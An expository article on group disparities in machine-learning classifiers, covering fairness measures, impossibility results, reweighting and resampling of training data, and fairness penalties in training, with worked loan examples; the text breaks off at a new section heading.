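# Reducing Group Disparities in Machine Learning: Resampling, Fairness Penalties, Post-processing and the Assumption of Complete Data

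## Group disparities and how they are measured

A classifier is a computer model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome for a person from recorded facts about them. Banks use classifiers to predict who will repay a loan, courts to predict who will reoffend, and hospitals to predict which patients are in danger. A classifier can be right most of the time overall and still turn away far more creditworthy people in one demographic group than in another. Researchers call these differences group disparities, and the field that tries to measure and reduce them is algorithmic fairness. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace concern about such disparities to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed rival definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and showed that the definitions could not all be satisfied at once.

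### Why training can leave groups with different error rates

X stands for a person's features, such as income and credit history. Y is the outcome, which is 1 if favourable (the person repays) and 0 if not. The model turns X into a score R, and the decision Ŷ is 1 (accept) when R exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. A is the group attribute, a recorded characteristic, such as race or sex, that defines the groups being compared.

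Training means searching for the model with the smallest average loss over n past examples:

(1/n) × Σ ℓ(Rᵢ, Yᵢ)

Here ℓ is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the actual outcome. With two groups, this average equals (n₀/n) × L₀ + (n₁/n) × L₁, where n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes and L₀ and L₁ are the average losses within each group. If group 0 supplies 90% of the examples, reducing L₀ lowers the average nine times as much as reducing L₁ by the same amount. The average does not measure how evenly the losses are spread between the groups.

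Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's expected error into three parts. Noise (N) is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available features. Bias (B) comes from a type of model too simple to fit the group, and variance (V) from having trained on one particular sample of people. The gap between groups is then

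|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

Having fewer examples for one group tends to raise its variance, and having less informative features raises its noise. A better algorithm cannot reduce this noise. If noise differs between groups, a model can close the gap only by using new information or by predicting worse than it could for at least one group.

Chen and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. It missed 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women, with a margin of error of more than six percentage points on the figure for women. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 examples cut this gap by 40%, but the fitted curves levelled off at a gap of about four points, which suggests that adding more data of the same kind would not close it. The gap was largest among executives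 and managers, where the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suspect that the features explain male managers' pay better than female managers' pay.

Using much larger census samples, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found in *Retiring Adult* that a bigger training set did not necessarily shrink disparities. This fits the decomposition, since extra rows of the same kind mainly reduce variance. Measurement error can create a disparity even when it is equally large for everyone. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows this for linear regression. Random error in a feature flattens the fitted line and pulls predictions towards the population average, so the group whose average is further from it has larger errors. This is often the smaller group, because the larger one dominates the population average.

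Differences in base rates also contribute to disparities. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the favourable outcome. In lending, a model that minimises the number of errors accepts applicants who are more likely than not to repay. Suppose group membership were the only information in the features, and 70% of one group and 30% of the other would repay. The model would accept everyone in the first group and reject everyone in the second, including the 30% who would repay. The features in real data reduce this disparity but do not eliminate it.

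Differences in base rates do not fully explain differences in error rates between groups. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care, error rates were very different for Hispanic and Black patients, even though their death rates were similar (10.3% and 10.9%). White patients were the largest group but did not get the most accurate predictions.

### The measures, on one loan example

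In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 loan applicants, group 0 has 600 people, of whom 420 would repay, and group 1 has 400, of whom 200 would repay. A classifier accepts 80% of the people who would repay in group 0 and 60% of those in group 1. It also accepts 20% of the people who would not repay in each group.

The 80% and 60% are true positive rates, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), the probability of acceptance among people with the favourable outcome. The 20% is the false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0). The other figures can be worked out from these rates by counting.

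| Measure | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 420 of 600 (70%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 20 points |
| Acceptance rate | 372 of 600 (62%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 22 points |
| True positive rate | 336 of 420 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 20 points |
| False positive rate | 36 of 180 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0 points |
| Error rate | 120 of 600 (20%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 10 points |
| Share of accepted people who repay | 336 of 372 (90%) | 120 of 160 (75%) | 15 points |

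Demographic parity requires every group to have the same acceptance rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The classifier selects 62% of one group and 40% of the other, a gap of 22 percentage points. Lawyers often prefer to compare the rates as a ratio. Under the four-fifths rule from US employment law, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. Here the ratio is 40/62, or about 65%, which is below that threshold. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the rule as a general convention in fairness research.

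The other two criteria come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Equal opportunity compares only the people who have the favourable outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

Equalised odds adds the same condition for people who do not have it:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1

The loan classifier fails equal opportunity by 20 points, so it also fails equalised odds, even though its false positive rates are equal across groups. The size of the equalised-odds gap depends on the formula. Some authors take the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates, which is 20 points here. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, average the two differences, which gives 10 points. Their formula keeps the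 signs, so differences in opposite directions can cancel.

The same classifier thus has a gap of 0, 10, 20 or 22 points, depending on the measure, and improving the model would not remove the disagreement. A perfect predictor would accept the 420 people in group 0 and the 200 in group 1 who would repay, and nobody else. Its true positive rate would be 100% and its false positive rate 0% in both groups, so it would satisfy equalised odds. But it would accept 70% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, which violates demographic parity by 20 points. To restore parity, the lender would have to make mistakes deliberately, for instance by lending to 80 people in group 1 who would default or refusing 120 people in group 0 who would repay.

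Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity for this and for putting no condition on who gets accepted within a group. The lender could accept the same 372 people from group 0 and pick 248 people from group 1 by lottery. Both acceptance rates would be 62%, but about half of the new borrowers in group 1 would default, compared with a tenth in group 0.

Parity still has advantages. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) point out in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that it needs no record of true outcomes, which is one reason many legal and professional frameworks rely on it. Equal opportunity and equalised odds use the recorded outcome as the standard of merit, so they carry over any past discrimination that shaped it.

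Every measure in the table is subject to sampling error. With 200 repayers in group 1, an observed true positive rate of 60% has a margin of error of about plus or minus seven points, but with 20 repayers the margin would be about 21 points, as large as the whole gap. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) shows that audits with a fixed cut-off often flag small groups for what is essentially noise and miss real disparities in large ones, and proposes a statistical test that adapts to group size.

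These measures depend only on the joint distribution of group, outcome and decision. Hardt and colleagues prove that situations with quite different causes can produce identical figures, even though people might judge those situations differently.

### What cannot hold at once

Demographic parity and equalised odds conflict for imperfect classifiers too, and a line of algebra shows by how much. Write p for a group's base rate, TPR for its true positive rate and FPR for its false positive rate. The group's acceptance rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If equalised odds holds, both groups share the same TPR and FPR, and subtracting one acceptance rate from the other leaves

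acceptance gap = (p₀ − p₁) × (TPR − FPR)

If the lender raised group 1's true positive rate to 80%, equalised odds would hold, but the acceptance gap would still be 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 points. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, which means that the decision is unrelated to whether people repay. Bargh and colleagues prove this and give an example with 8,000 mortgage applications in which a third of one group and a tenth of the other repay. Their classifier selects 30% of the repayers and 30% of the non-repayers in each group, so it meets both criteria but is no more useful than selecting applicants at random.

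The better-known results grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. "Positive" has the opposite sense here: it means that the score marks a defendant as high risk. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to carry a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right, because four quantities are tied together:

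FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a positive decision who turn out to have the positive outcome (the last row of the loan table). If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot also have the same true and false positive rates, unless the classifier produces no false positives or no true positives. In the loan example, if PPV and the true positive rate are both 80% in each group, the false positive rate has to be 47% in group 0 and 20% in group 1. In the COMPAS data, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable at any cut-off that gave both groups the same PPV.

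Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the counterpart for scores. They consider three conditions:

- calibration within groups: of the people in a group who receive a score of 0.7, 70% have the positive outcome, and likewise for every other score;
- balance for the positive class: people who have the positive outcome receive the same average score in both groups;
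- balance for the negative class: so do people who do not have it.

Whether a person or an algorithm makes the predictions, all three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. In the loan example, calibration forces the average score in each group to equal its base rate, 0.7 in one and 0.5 in the other. Let h be the average score of people who repay and l that of people who do not. Balance makes h and l the same in both groups, so 0.7h + 0.3l = 0.7 and 0.5h + 0.5l = 0.5. The only solution is h = 1 and l = 0, a score that is never wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

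This matters less in practice when the base rates are close together. If the rates were 52% and 50%, the 12-point acceptance gap above would shrink to about one point.

Matsui Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of three broad conditions across both groups: the same distribution of scores, the same distribution of scores among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for a given score. They also prove that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness, because some further criterion will fail whenever the groups' data differ at all. This second result is less damning than it sounds, since the criterion that fails may compare the groups on a combination of features that nobody has a reason to care about.

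So someone has to choose a measure, and the choice depends on how the decision affects people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates where a positive decision means detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor compares with a single threshold. Readers of a study that reports only one measure can't tell how its method affected the others.

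### The recurring datasets

Much of the evidence on how to reduce disparities comes from a few public datasets.

- Adult: 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey; the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year.
- COMPAS: defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the COMPAS system scored in 2013 and 2014; the task is to predict who reoffends within two years.
- The American Community Survey tasks: five prediction problems (income, public health insurance, change of address, employment, commuting time) that Ding and colleagues built, with between 620,937 and 3,236,107 people each in the 2018 national data.

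*A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 48 studies that used the Adult dataset and 30 that used COMPAS. Studies that name the same dataset may still use different data. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) lists Adult with 32,560 rows, while *Where to Intervene?* (2026) uses 47,621. For COMPAS, Chouldechova kept 6,150 defendants and *Where to Intervene?* keeps 5,050.

A deeper flaw in Adult is its income threshold of $50,000. In 1994 that income was at the 76th percentile overall, but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A model that predicts an income below the threshold for nearly every woman is therefore highly accurate on women. Ding and colleagues found that a standard logistic regression was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% accurate for women. By error rate this model favours women, but the random forest that Chen and colleagues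 trained on the same task favours men by true positive rate. Moving the threshold also changed how much accuracy a method lost in reaching parity, so a result on Adult alone is weak evidence about lending or hiring.

### Where methods intervene, and what they assume

Methods for reducing disparities act before, during or after training. Pre-processing changes the training data. In-processing changes the training itself, often by adding a fairness penalty to the loss. Post-processing leaves the trained model as it is and changes its decisions, usually with a separate threshold for each group. Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite a 2024 review that found 123 publications on pre-processing, 212 on in-processing and 56 on post-processing.

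Nearly all of these methods assume complete data, meaning training data that records every feature, outcome and group label for people representative of those the model will be used on. Hardt and colleagues, for example, assume a sample in which X, A and Y are all present, but the records of banks, courts and hospitals are often missing at least one of them.

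## Reweighting and resampling the training data

Pre-processing methods try to remove the link between group and outcome from the training data, so that a model has less of it to learn. The best known is reweighing, which leaves every record as it is and changes how much each one counts. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each training example a weight that depends only on its group a and its outcome y:

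w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

Each example's weight is the share of examples that would have its group and outcome if the two were independent, divided by the share that actually has them. Combinations rarer than they would be under independence get a weight above 1.

In the loan pool from the previous section, 400 of the 1,000 applicants belong to group 1 and 620 of the 1,000 would repay. If repayment were independent of group, 0.4 × 0.62 = 24.8% of the pool would be repayers from group 1. The actual share is 20%, so each repayer from group 1 gets a weight of 0.248/0.2 = 1.24.

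| | Applicants | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, repays | 420 | 0.89 | 372 |
| Group 0, defaults | 180 | 1.27 | 228 |
| Group 1, repays | 200 | 1.24 | 248 |
| Group 1, defaults | 200 | 0.76 | 152 |

The weighted base rates are 372/600 and 248/400, both 62%. The group sizes and the overall repayment rate stay the same.

Training then minimises the weighted loss, (1/n) × Σ wᵢ ℓ(Rᵢ, Yᵢ), so rejecting a repayer from group 1 adds more to the loss than accepting a defaulter from that group. In an accurate model that uses each applicant's group as an input, the weights multiply the odds of repayment by 1.24/0.76 = 1.63 in group 1 and by 0.70 in group 0. If the model accepts anyone whose weighted probability of repaying is above 50%, it accepts people in group 1 whose real probability is above 38% and people in group 0 whose real probability is above 59%. A lender could also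 set such cut-offs directly, after training. Kamiran and Calders prefer to use the group only in training, partly because a company may be legally accountable for decisions that depend on group membership.

Calculating the weights requires the group and outcome of every training example, but a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

### Resampling, relabelling and balancing

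Some learning algorithms cannot use weights. For these, Kamiran and Calders resample the data in the same proportions. In uniform sampling, they draw 248 examples with replacement from the 200 repayers in group 1, 152 from the 200 defaulters, and so on. Their preferential sampling reaches the same totals by ranking the examples with a preliminary model, then duplicating and deleting those closest to the decision boundary, on the theory that past discrimination mostly affected borderline cases.

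A more intrusive method, called massaging, changes recorded outcomes. The number of pairs to relabel is the gap in base rates times n₀n₁/n, here 0.2 × 600 × 400/1,000 = 48. Massaging marks the 48 most promising defaulters in group 1 as repayers and the 48 least promising repayers in group 0 as defaulters, which brings both base rates to 62%. This makes some sense if the recorded outcome is a manager's biased hiring decision, but it is harder to defend for a loan default that really happened.

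Reweighing is easy to confuse with balancing group sizes, in which a developer gives everyone in group 1 a weight of 1.25 and everyone in group 0 a weight of 0.83, so that each group counts as 500 people. The base rates remain 70% and 50%, so the association between group and outcome doesn't change. Balancing group sizes can still help when a model fits the smaller group poorly.

Alternatively, a developer can make each of the four combinations of group and outcome count as 250 people. Training then minimises the plain average of four error rates, which are the share of repayers refused and the share of defaulters accepted in each group. Equalised odds compares these rates between groups, but a low average does not make them equal. This balancing also lowers the overall base rate from 62% to 50%, which tends to make the model accept fewer people.

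| Method | Change to the loan data | Base rates afterwards | Disparity it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Weights from 0.76 to 1.27 | 62% and 62% | Demographic parity |
| Resampling in the same proportions | Duplicates and deletes records | 62% and 62% | Demographic parity |
| Massaging | Relabels 48 people in each group | 62% and 62% | Demographic parity |
| Balancing group sizes | Each group counts as 500 | 70% and 50% | Gap in overall error rates |
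| Balancing group-by-outcome cells | Each cell counts as 250 | 50% and 50% | Equalised odds |

### Do balanced data give balanced decisions?

The case for reweighing rests on four premises:

1. A model trained to predict recorded outcomes picks up their association with group.
2. The weights remove that association from the training data.
3. The training procedure responds to the weights.
4. If group and outcome are independent in the weighted data, the model's decisions on new people will be nearly independent of group.

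Simple arithmetic shows that the weights remove the association. There is also good evidence that models pick up the association even when they do not see the group. Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree on the Adult data with and without the sex column. The gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions was 16.5 points with the column and 16.7 without it, because other features, such as marital status and occupation, carry much of the same information. In Dutch census data, removing the column cut the gap from 34.9 to 17.9 points.

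The last premise is the weak one, and Kamiran and Calders call the result only "likely". Reweighing makes the group independent of the outcome, but the model predicts from features. Everyone in the same group with the same outcome gets the same weight, so the distribution of features among, say, repayers in group 1 does not change.

Suppose the lender knows only whether each applicant has savings. Among applicants who repay, 80% in group 0 and 60% in group 1 have savings. Among those who default, 20% in each group do. Overall, 62% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 have savings, so having savings is correlated with group. In the unweighted data, 86% of applicants with savings and 35% of those without repay, so a model that minimises errors accepts only those with savings. Reweighting changes these repayment rates to 85% and 36%, so the model accepts the same people and the acceptance gap between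 the groups remains 22 points.

Telling the model each applicant's group would not help here, because the weights raise the apparent repayment rate of non-savers in group 1 only from 33% to 45%, which is still too low for acceptance. With more detailed features, some applicants would be close enough to the threshold for the weights to change their decisions. Their number depends on the data, so reweighing cannot guarantee any particular reduction in the disparity.

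*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) examines balancing more generally, using causal graphs, which are diagrams of which variables influence which. It finds that in many cases balancing the data does not selectively remove the unwanted dependencies, and that it can interfere with regularisation, the standard practice of penalising overly complex models.

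One response is to overcorrect or undercorrect on purpose. Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, edit the recorded group instead of the weights or outcomes. In the loan data, changing the recorded group of about 126 repayers from 0 to 1 would equalise the base rates. Because other features can act as proxies for the group, they search for the amount of editing that works best, which is not always the amount that brings the correlation between recorded group and outcome to zero. Across ten prediction tasks and six types of model, their method reduced the acceptance gap by 47% and the gap in true positive rates by 51% on average. The edits can work only if the model uses the recorded group as an input, since nothing else in the data changes.

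### The original experiments

Kamiran and Calders tested whether training on balanced data leads to balanced decisions. They used three datasets: the Adult data, a Dutch census with 60,420 records, and crime statistics for 1,994 US communities. They altered only the training data and measured accuracy and the acceptance gap on unaltered test data.

On the Adult dataset, preferential sampling cut a decision tree's acceptance gap from 16.5 to 3.3 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the most common outcome among the seven most similar training examples, the gap fell from 17.9 to 0.1 points. Reweighing and uniform sampling also reduced the gap, but massaging and preferential sampling generally gave a better trade-off between reducing the gap and preserving accuracy.

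Kamiran and Calders also prove how much accuracy a perfect predictor must lose to achieve parity when base rates differ. If the total number of acceptances stays the same, its error rate must rise by 2 × (n₀/n) × (n₁/n) × the gap in base rates. In the loan example this is 9.6%, or 96 wrong decisions, which equals the number of labels that massaging changes.

These experiments show that pre-processing can work well with simple models on standard datasets. Kamiran and Calders did not measure equal opportunity or equalised odds.

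### Models that can fit every training example

Weights matter when a model cannot fit every training example, because they determine which errors add most to the training loss. A logistic regression on the Adult dataset misclassifies many training examples whatever its coefficients, but a large neural network may be able to classify them all correctly, leaving no errors to trade off.

Such a network usually keeps training after its last mistake, reducing the loss by making its scores more extreme. For an example that is already on the correct side of the boundary, the usual loss is roughly

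w × e^(−s × m) = e^(−(s × m − ln w))

where m measures how far the example is from the boundary and s is the overall scale of the scores. A weight of 1.24 therefore has the same effect as reducing s × m by ln 1.24, or about 0.2. As s grows during training, this becomes negligible. For linear models, earlier theory shows that the boundary converges to the one with the widest margin between the two outcomes. This boundary depends on where the examples are, so neither weighting nor duplicating them moves it.

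In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found the same pattern in realistic networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 photographs, with weights of up to 256 to 1 in favour of either animal. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but the effect had largely disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. By then, changing the weights altered the networks' predictions no more than changing their random starting point did. Networks trained with 17 different weightings agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks that differed only in their starting point agreed on 78%.

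Stopping training early preserves some of the weights' effect, as do batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, and L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters. Dropout, another common form of regularisation, does not. Byrd and Lipton find this unsatisfying because the strength of the correction then depends on a setting that developers choose for other reasons. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained theoretically why the effect fades. Citing follow-up work, *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that weights can still affect how well a model generalises if training stops after finitely many steps.

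Deleting examples differs from weighting them because it changes which points the model has to fit. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) compares weighting with subsampling, which randomly deletes examples until every group is as small as the smallest. As models grew beyond the size needed to fit the training data, the error rate of the worst-off group rose with weighting and fell with subsampling. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the worst-group error was 15.1% for a large model with subsampling and 25.6% for a smaller model with weighting, though their average errors were almost the same. But subsampling discards data. Cutting every cell of the loan pool to the size of the smallest would remove 280 of the 1,000 applicants.

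Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, nevertheless found that balancing classes and groups, by subsampling or weighting, matched the best specialised methods and trained faster. Group labels were more useful for choosing among trained models than for training them. Choosing a model by its worst-group accuracy may partly explain why weighting still did well, since it can favour a model in which the weights still have an effect.

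Massaging does not have this problem, because a model that fits every example also fits the altered outcomes. Kamiran and Calders saw signs of this when they varied the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour classifier from 1 to 19. With fewer neighbours, the classifier followed individual training examples more closely, and both the acceptance gap and accuracy were lower.

### Searching for better weights

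Recent methods calculate weights from more than group and outcome counts. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example were removed. The method calculates how removing each example would affect the loss in each group, reduces the weights of examples whose removal would help the disadvantaged group relative to the other, and retrains the model. Unlike reweighing, it can give different weights to people with the same group and outcome, and so change the distribution of features among them.

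Yang and colleagues tested it on seven datasets with four disparity measures. With logistic regression, the version with individual weights cut the disparity by more than half in 19 of the 28 combinations. They also compared it with the two kinds of balancing described above. For a neural network on Adult, the results were:

| Weighting | Acceptance gap (points) | Gaps in true and false positive rates, combined (points) | Accuracy |
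|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 20.2 | 84.2% |
| Equal group sizes | 18.5 | 19.4 | 84.4% |
| Equal group-by-outcome cells | 20.2 | 10.9 | 80.3% |
| Influence functions | 17.3 | 14.2 | 84.1% |

Yang and colleagues define the combined gap as an average of two rate differences, which cannot exceed 1. Some of their values are above 1, so the figures appear to be sums.

Balancing group sizes changed little. Balancing the cells nearly halved the combined gap but slightly widened the acceptance gap, which fits the connection between cell balancing and equalised odds. Influence-based weights reduced accuracy by almost nothing, but most of the acceptance gap remained.

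The ranking also varied between datasets. On COMPAS, balancing the cells cut the network's acceptance gap from 16.0 to 3.7 points, while influence-based weights cut it to 8.4. On a German credit dataset with only 1,000 people, balancing the cells increased the gap from 13.5 to 25.3 points. Yang and colleagues give no margins of error, and differences on such a small dataset could be largely noise.

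A more direct approach is to find the weights by evolutionary search. In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) start with 20 random sets of weights, each with one weight between 0 and 2 for every combination of group and outcome. They train a model with each set, then combine and randomly alter the sets that give the best trade-offs between predictive performance and fairness. The search runs for 50 generations and evaluates 1,000 models in total.

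One study compared evolved weights, Kamiran and Calders's weights and equal weights on 11 datasets, using random forests and 20 different splits of the data. Methods scored higher if they offered a wide range of good trade-offs between the two goals being tested. Evolved weights did significantly better on 10 datasets when the goals were accuracy and demographic parity, but on only 2 when a measure based on false negatives replaced parity. When accuracy was replaced by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a model ranks people, evolved weights did significantly better on 7 datasets with demographic parity and on 5 with the false-negative measure.

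Kamiran and Calders's weights did not give significantly different results from equal weights. This is weaker evidence against reweighing than it seems, because reweighing produces only one set of weights. Its 1,000 models therefore differed only in their random seeds, while the evolutionary search could try many different trade-offs. Saini and colleagues also chose each method's best models using their scores on the test data, which makes all the methods look better than they would in practice.

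They warn that a search can find bad ways to satisfy a fairness measure. In their toy example, a model accepts neither of the two people in group A and three of the four in group B. After reweighting, it accepts only one person in group B. The acceptance gap falls from 75 to 25 points and accuracy stays at 67%, but nobody in group A benefits and a qualified person in group B is now rejected. Narrowing a gap by making the better-off group worse off, without helping the other group, is called levelling down.

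### A gap hidden by the test data

All these evaluations compare models with recorded outcomes, which may themselves reflect discrimination. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem using an experiment in which economists sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The résumés were comparable apart from the applicant's age, so a difference in callback rates was evidence of discrimination. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones, whom the paper combines into one "older" group.

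They randomly deleted older applicants without a callback until the two age groups' callback rates matched, then trained models to predict callbacks. Doing this to the full dataset would remove about 6,300 of 21,945 people. Their main measure was the younger group's false positive rate minus the older group's. A positive gap means that, among applicants who did not get a callback, the models more often predicted one for younger people.

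For a random forest, resampling changed this gap from 3.8 points to −3.1, so the model seemed to favour older applicants slightly. But the test data still contained the employers' biased decisions, so Sariola and colleagues used a second model to estimate how much each applicant's age had affected the chance of a callback. They used these estimates to change test outcomes until both groups had the same callback rate. Measured against the repaired outcomes, the gap in favour of younger applicants was 4.2 points for the resampled random forest and 9.5 points for a neural network.

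The repaired outcomes are also estimates. The paper says the procedure changes the outcomes that age most likely affected, but for older applicants the printed algorithm selects those with the smallest estimated benefit from being younger, which seems to be the wrong way round. The models also predicted callbacks poorly, with an AUC just under 0.6, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The exact size of the hidden gap is therefore uncertain, but the reversal shows how much a false positive rate can depend on whose decisions count as correct.

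Applying the same repair to the training data reduced the random forest's gap to 1.7 points and lowered its AUC by about one point. This comparison favours the repair, because the same procedure also produced the test outcomes.

Sariola and colleagues then made another feature predict age by selecting résumés so that 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill that employers valued. After resampling, the neural network appeared to favour older applicants by 11 points on the original test outcomes, but it favoured younger applicants by 27 points on the repaired outcomes.

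## Adding fairness penalties and constraints to the training loss

Balancing the training data changes a model's decisions only indirectly. In-processing methods put the disparity into the training objective itself, most simply as a fairness penalty:

minimise L(θ) + λ × D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L for the average loss, D for a measure of the disparity between groups, and λ for the strength of the penalty. The alternative is a constraint:

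minimise L(θ) subject to D(θ) ≤ τ

where τ is the largest disparity the developer will accept.

Suppose a lender is choosing between two models. Model 1 is the loan classifier from the first section, with an error rate of 24% and an acceptance gap of 22 points. Model 2 has an error rate of 26% and a gap of 8 points. If L is the error rate, the penalised objectives are 0.24 + 0.22λ and 0.26 + 0.08λ, which are equal when λ = 0.02/0.14, or about 0.14. Below that value, model 1 has the lower objective, and above it, model 2 does. λ therefore sets how much extra error to accept for a smaller gap. At 0.14, closing seven points of the gap is worth one extra point of error, or ten more wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants. The data cannot determine λ, so someone has to choose it. Someone has to choose τ as well, but τ is in the same units as the gap.

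A third model has 25.5% error and a 14-point gap. A constraint of τ = 15 points selects it, because model 1 exceeds the limit and model 2 makes more errors. No value of λ selects it, because model 3 beats model 1 only if λ is above 0.19 and model 2 only if λ is below 0.08. On a plot of error against gap, model 3 lies above the straight line between the other two, and minimizing a weighted sum never selects a model in that position.

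If the loss and the disparity measure are convex functions of the parameters (roughly, bowl-shaped), then under mild conditions each constrained solution also minimises the penalised objective for some λ. For neural networks, these functions are not convex. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the example of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. The constrained solution is the point where sin x = ε, but as λ rises past 1, the penalised solution jumps from π/2 to 0, skipping every point between.

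They also object that tuning λ requires repeated training runs. A search over penalty strengths took seven runs to train a network that used half of its parameters, while a constrained method can do it in one. Finally, they object that penalties weaken accountability, because lowering λ relaxes a requirement but can pass for routine tuning, whereas raising τ is a visible change.

Ramirez and colleagues illustrate the constrained approach with a method that adjusts λ during training. Each step adds a multiple of D − τ to λ but never lets λ fall below zero, so the penalty grows while the disparity D exceeds the limit τ and shrinks once D is below it. They concede that a constraint met on the training data may still fail on new data.

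### Substitutes for the gap in decisions

Neural networks and many other models learn by gradient descent, which changes each parameter slightly in whichever direction lowers the objective. Gradient descent can't directly reduce a gap in yes-or-no decisions, because a tiny change in the parameters usually moves nobody across the threshold and leaves the gap unchanged. When one more applicant from group 1 does cross, the gap jumps by 1/400, or a quarter of a percentage point. Because the gap's slope is zero almost everywhere, developers penalise a smoother quantity instead.

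Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, use the covariance between group and score:

(1/n) × Σ (Aᵢ − Ā) × dᵢ

Here dᵢ is person i's distance from the decision boundary, positive on the accepting side, and Ā is the average of the group attribute. With groups coded 0 and 1, the covariance equals the product of the two group shares times the difference between the groups' average distances. For the loan pool, the product of the shares is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. In linear models, a limit on the covariance is a convex constraint, so training remains easy. Zafar and colleagues also minimise the covariance subject to a limit on the loss. This version reflects a US legal doctrine under which business necessity can justify some disparity.

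Toshihiro Kamishima and colleagues' prejudice remover, from 2012, penalises mutual information instead:

I(A; Ŷ) = Σ P(a, ŷ) × log [P(a, ŷ) / (P(a) × P(ŷ))]

The sum runs over every combination of group and decision, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) extend the method to many groups and several fairness criteria. For example, they handle equal opportunity by calculating the mutual information only among people with Y = 1. They make the penalty smooth by using predicted probabilities in place of decisions. In the loan example, a gap of 22 points corresponds to a mutual information of 0.023, and halving the gap cuts the mutual information to about a quarter of that value. Small gaps therefore add very little to the objective, and closing the last few points takes a large λ.

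A third approach trains an adversary, a second model that learns to predict the group from the classifier's score. The classifier minimises its own loss minus λ times the adversary's loss. If even the best possible adversary can predict the group no better than from the group sizes alone, the score contains no information about the group, and demographic parity holds at every threshold. If the adversary is also given the true outcome, the target becomes equalised odds. In practice, the adversary may be too weak to detect a dependence that exists.

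Other penalties apply to the network's embedding, the list of numbers from which the last layer calculates the score. The method in *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) learns to sort these numbers into two parts, one of which collects the information about the group. The classifier uses only the other part, and the penalty discourages any dependence between that part and the group. The penalty uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect non-linear dependence.

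### When the substitute is zero and the gap is not

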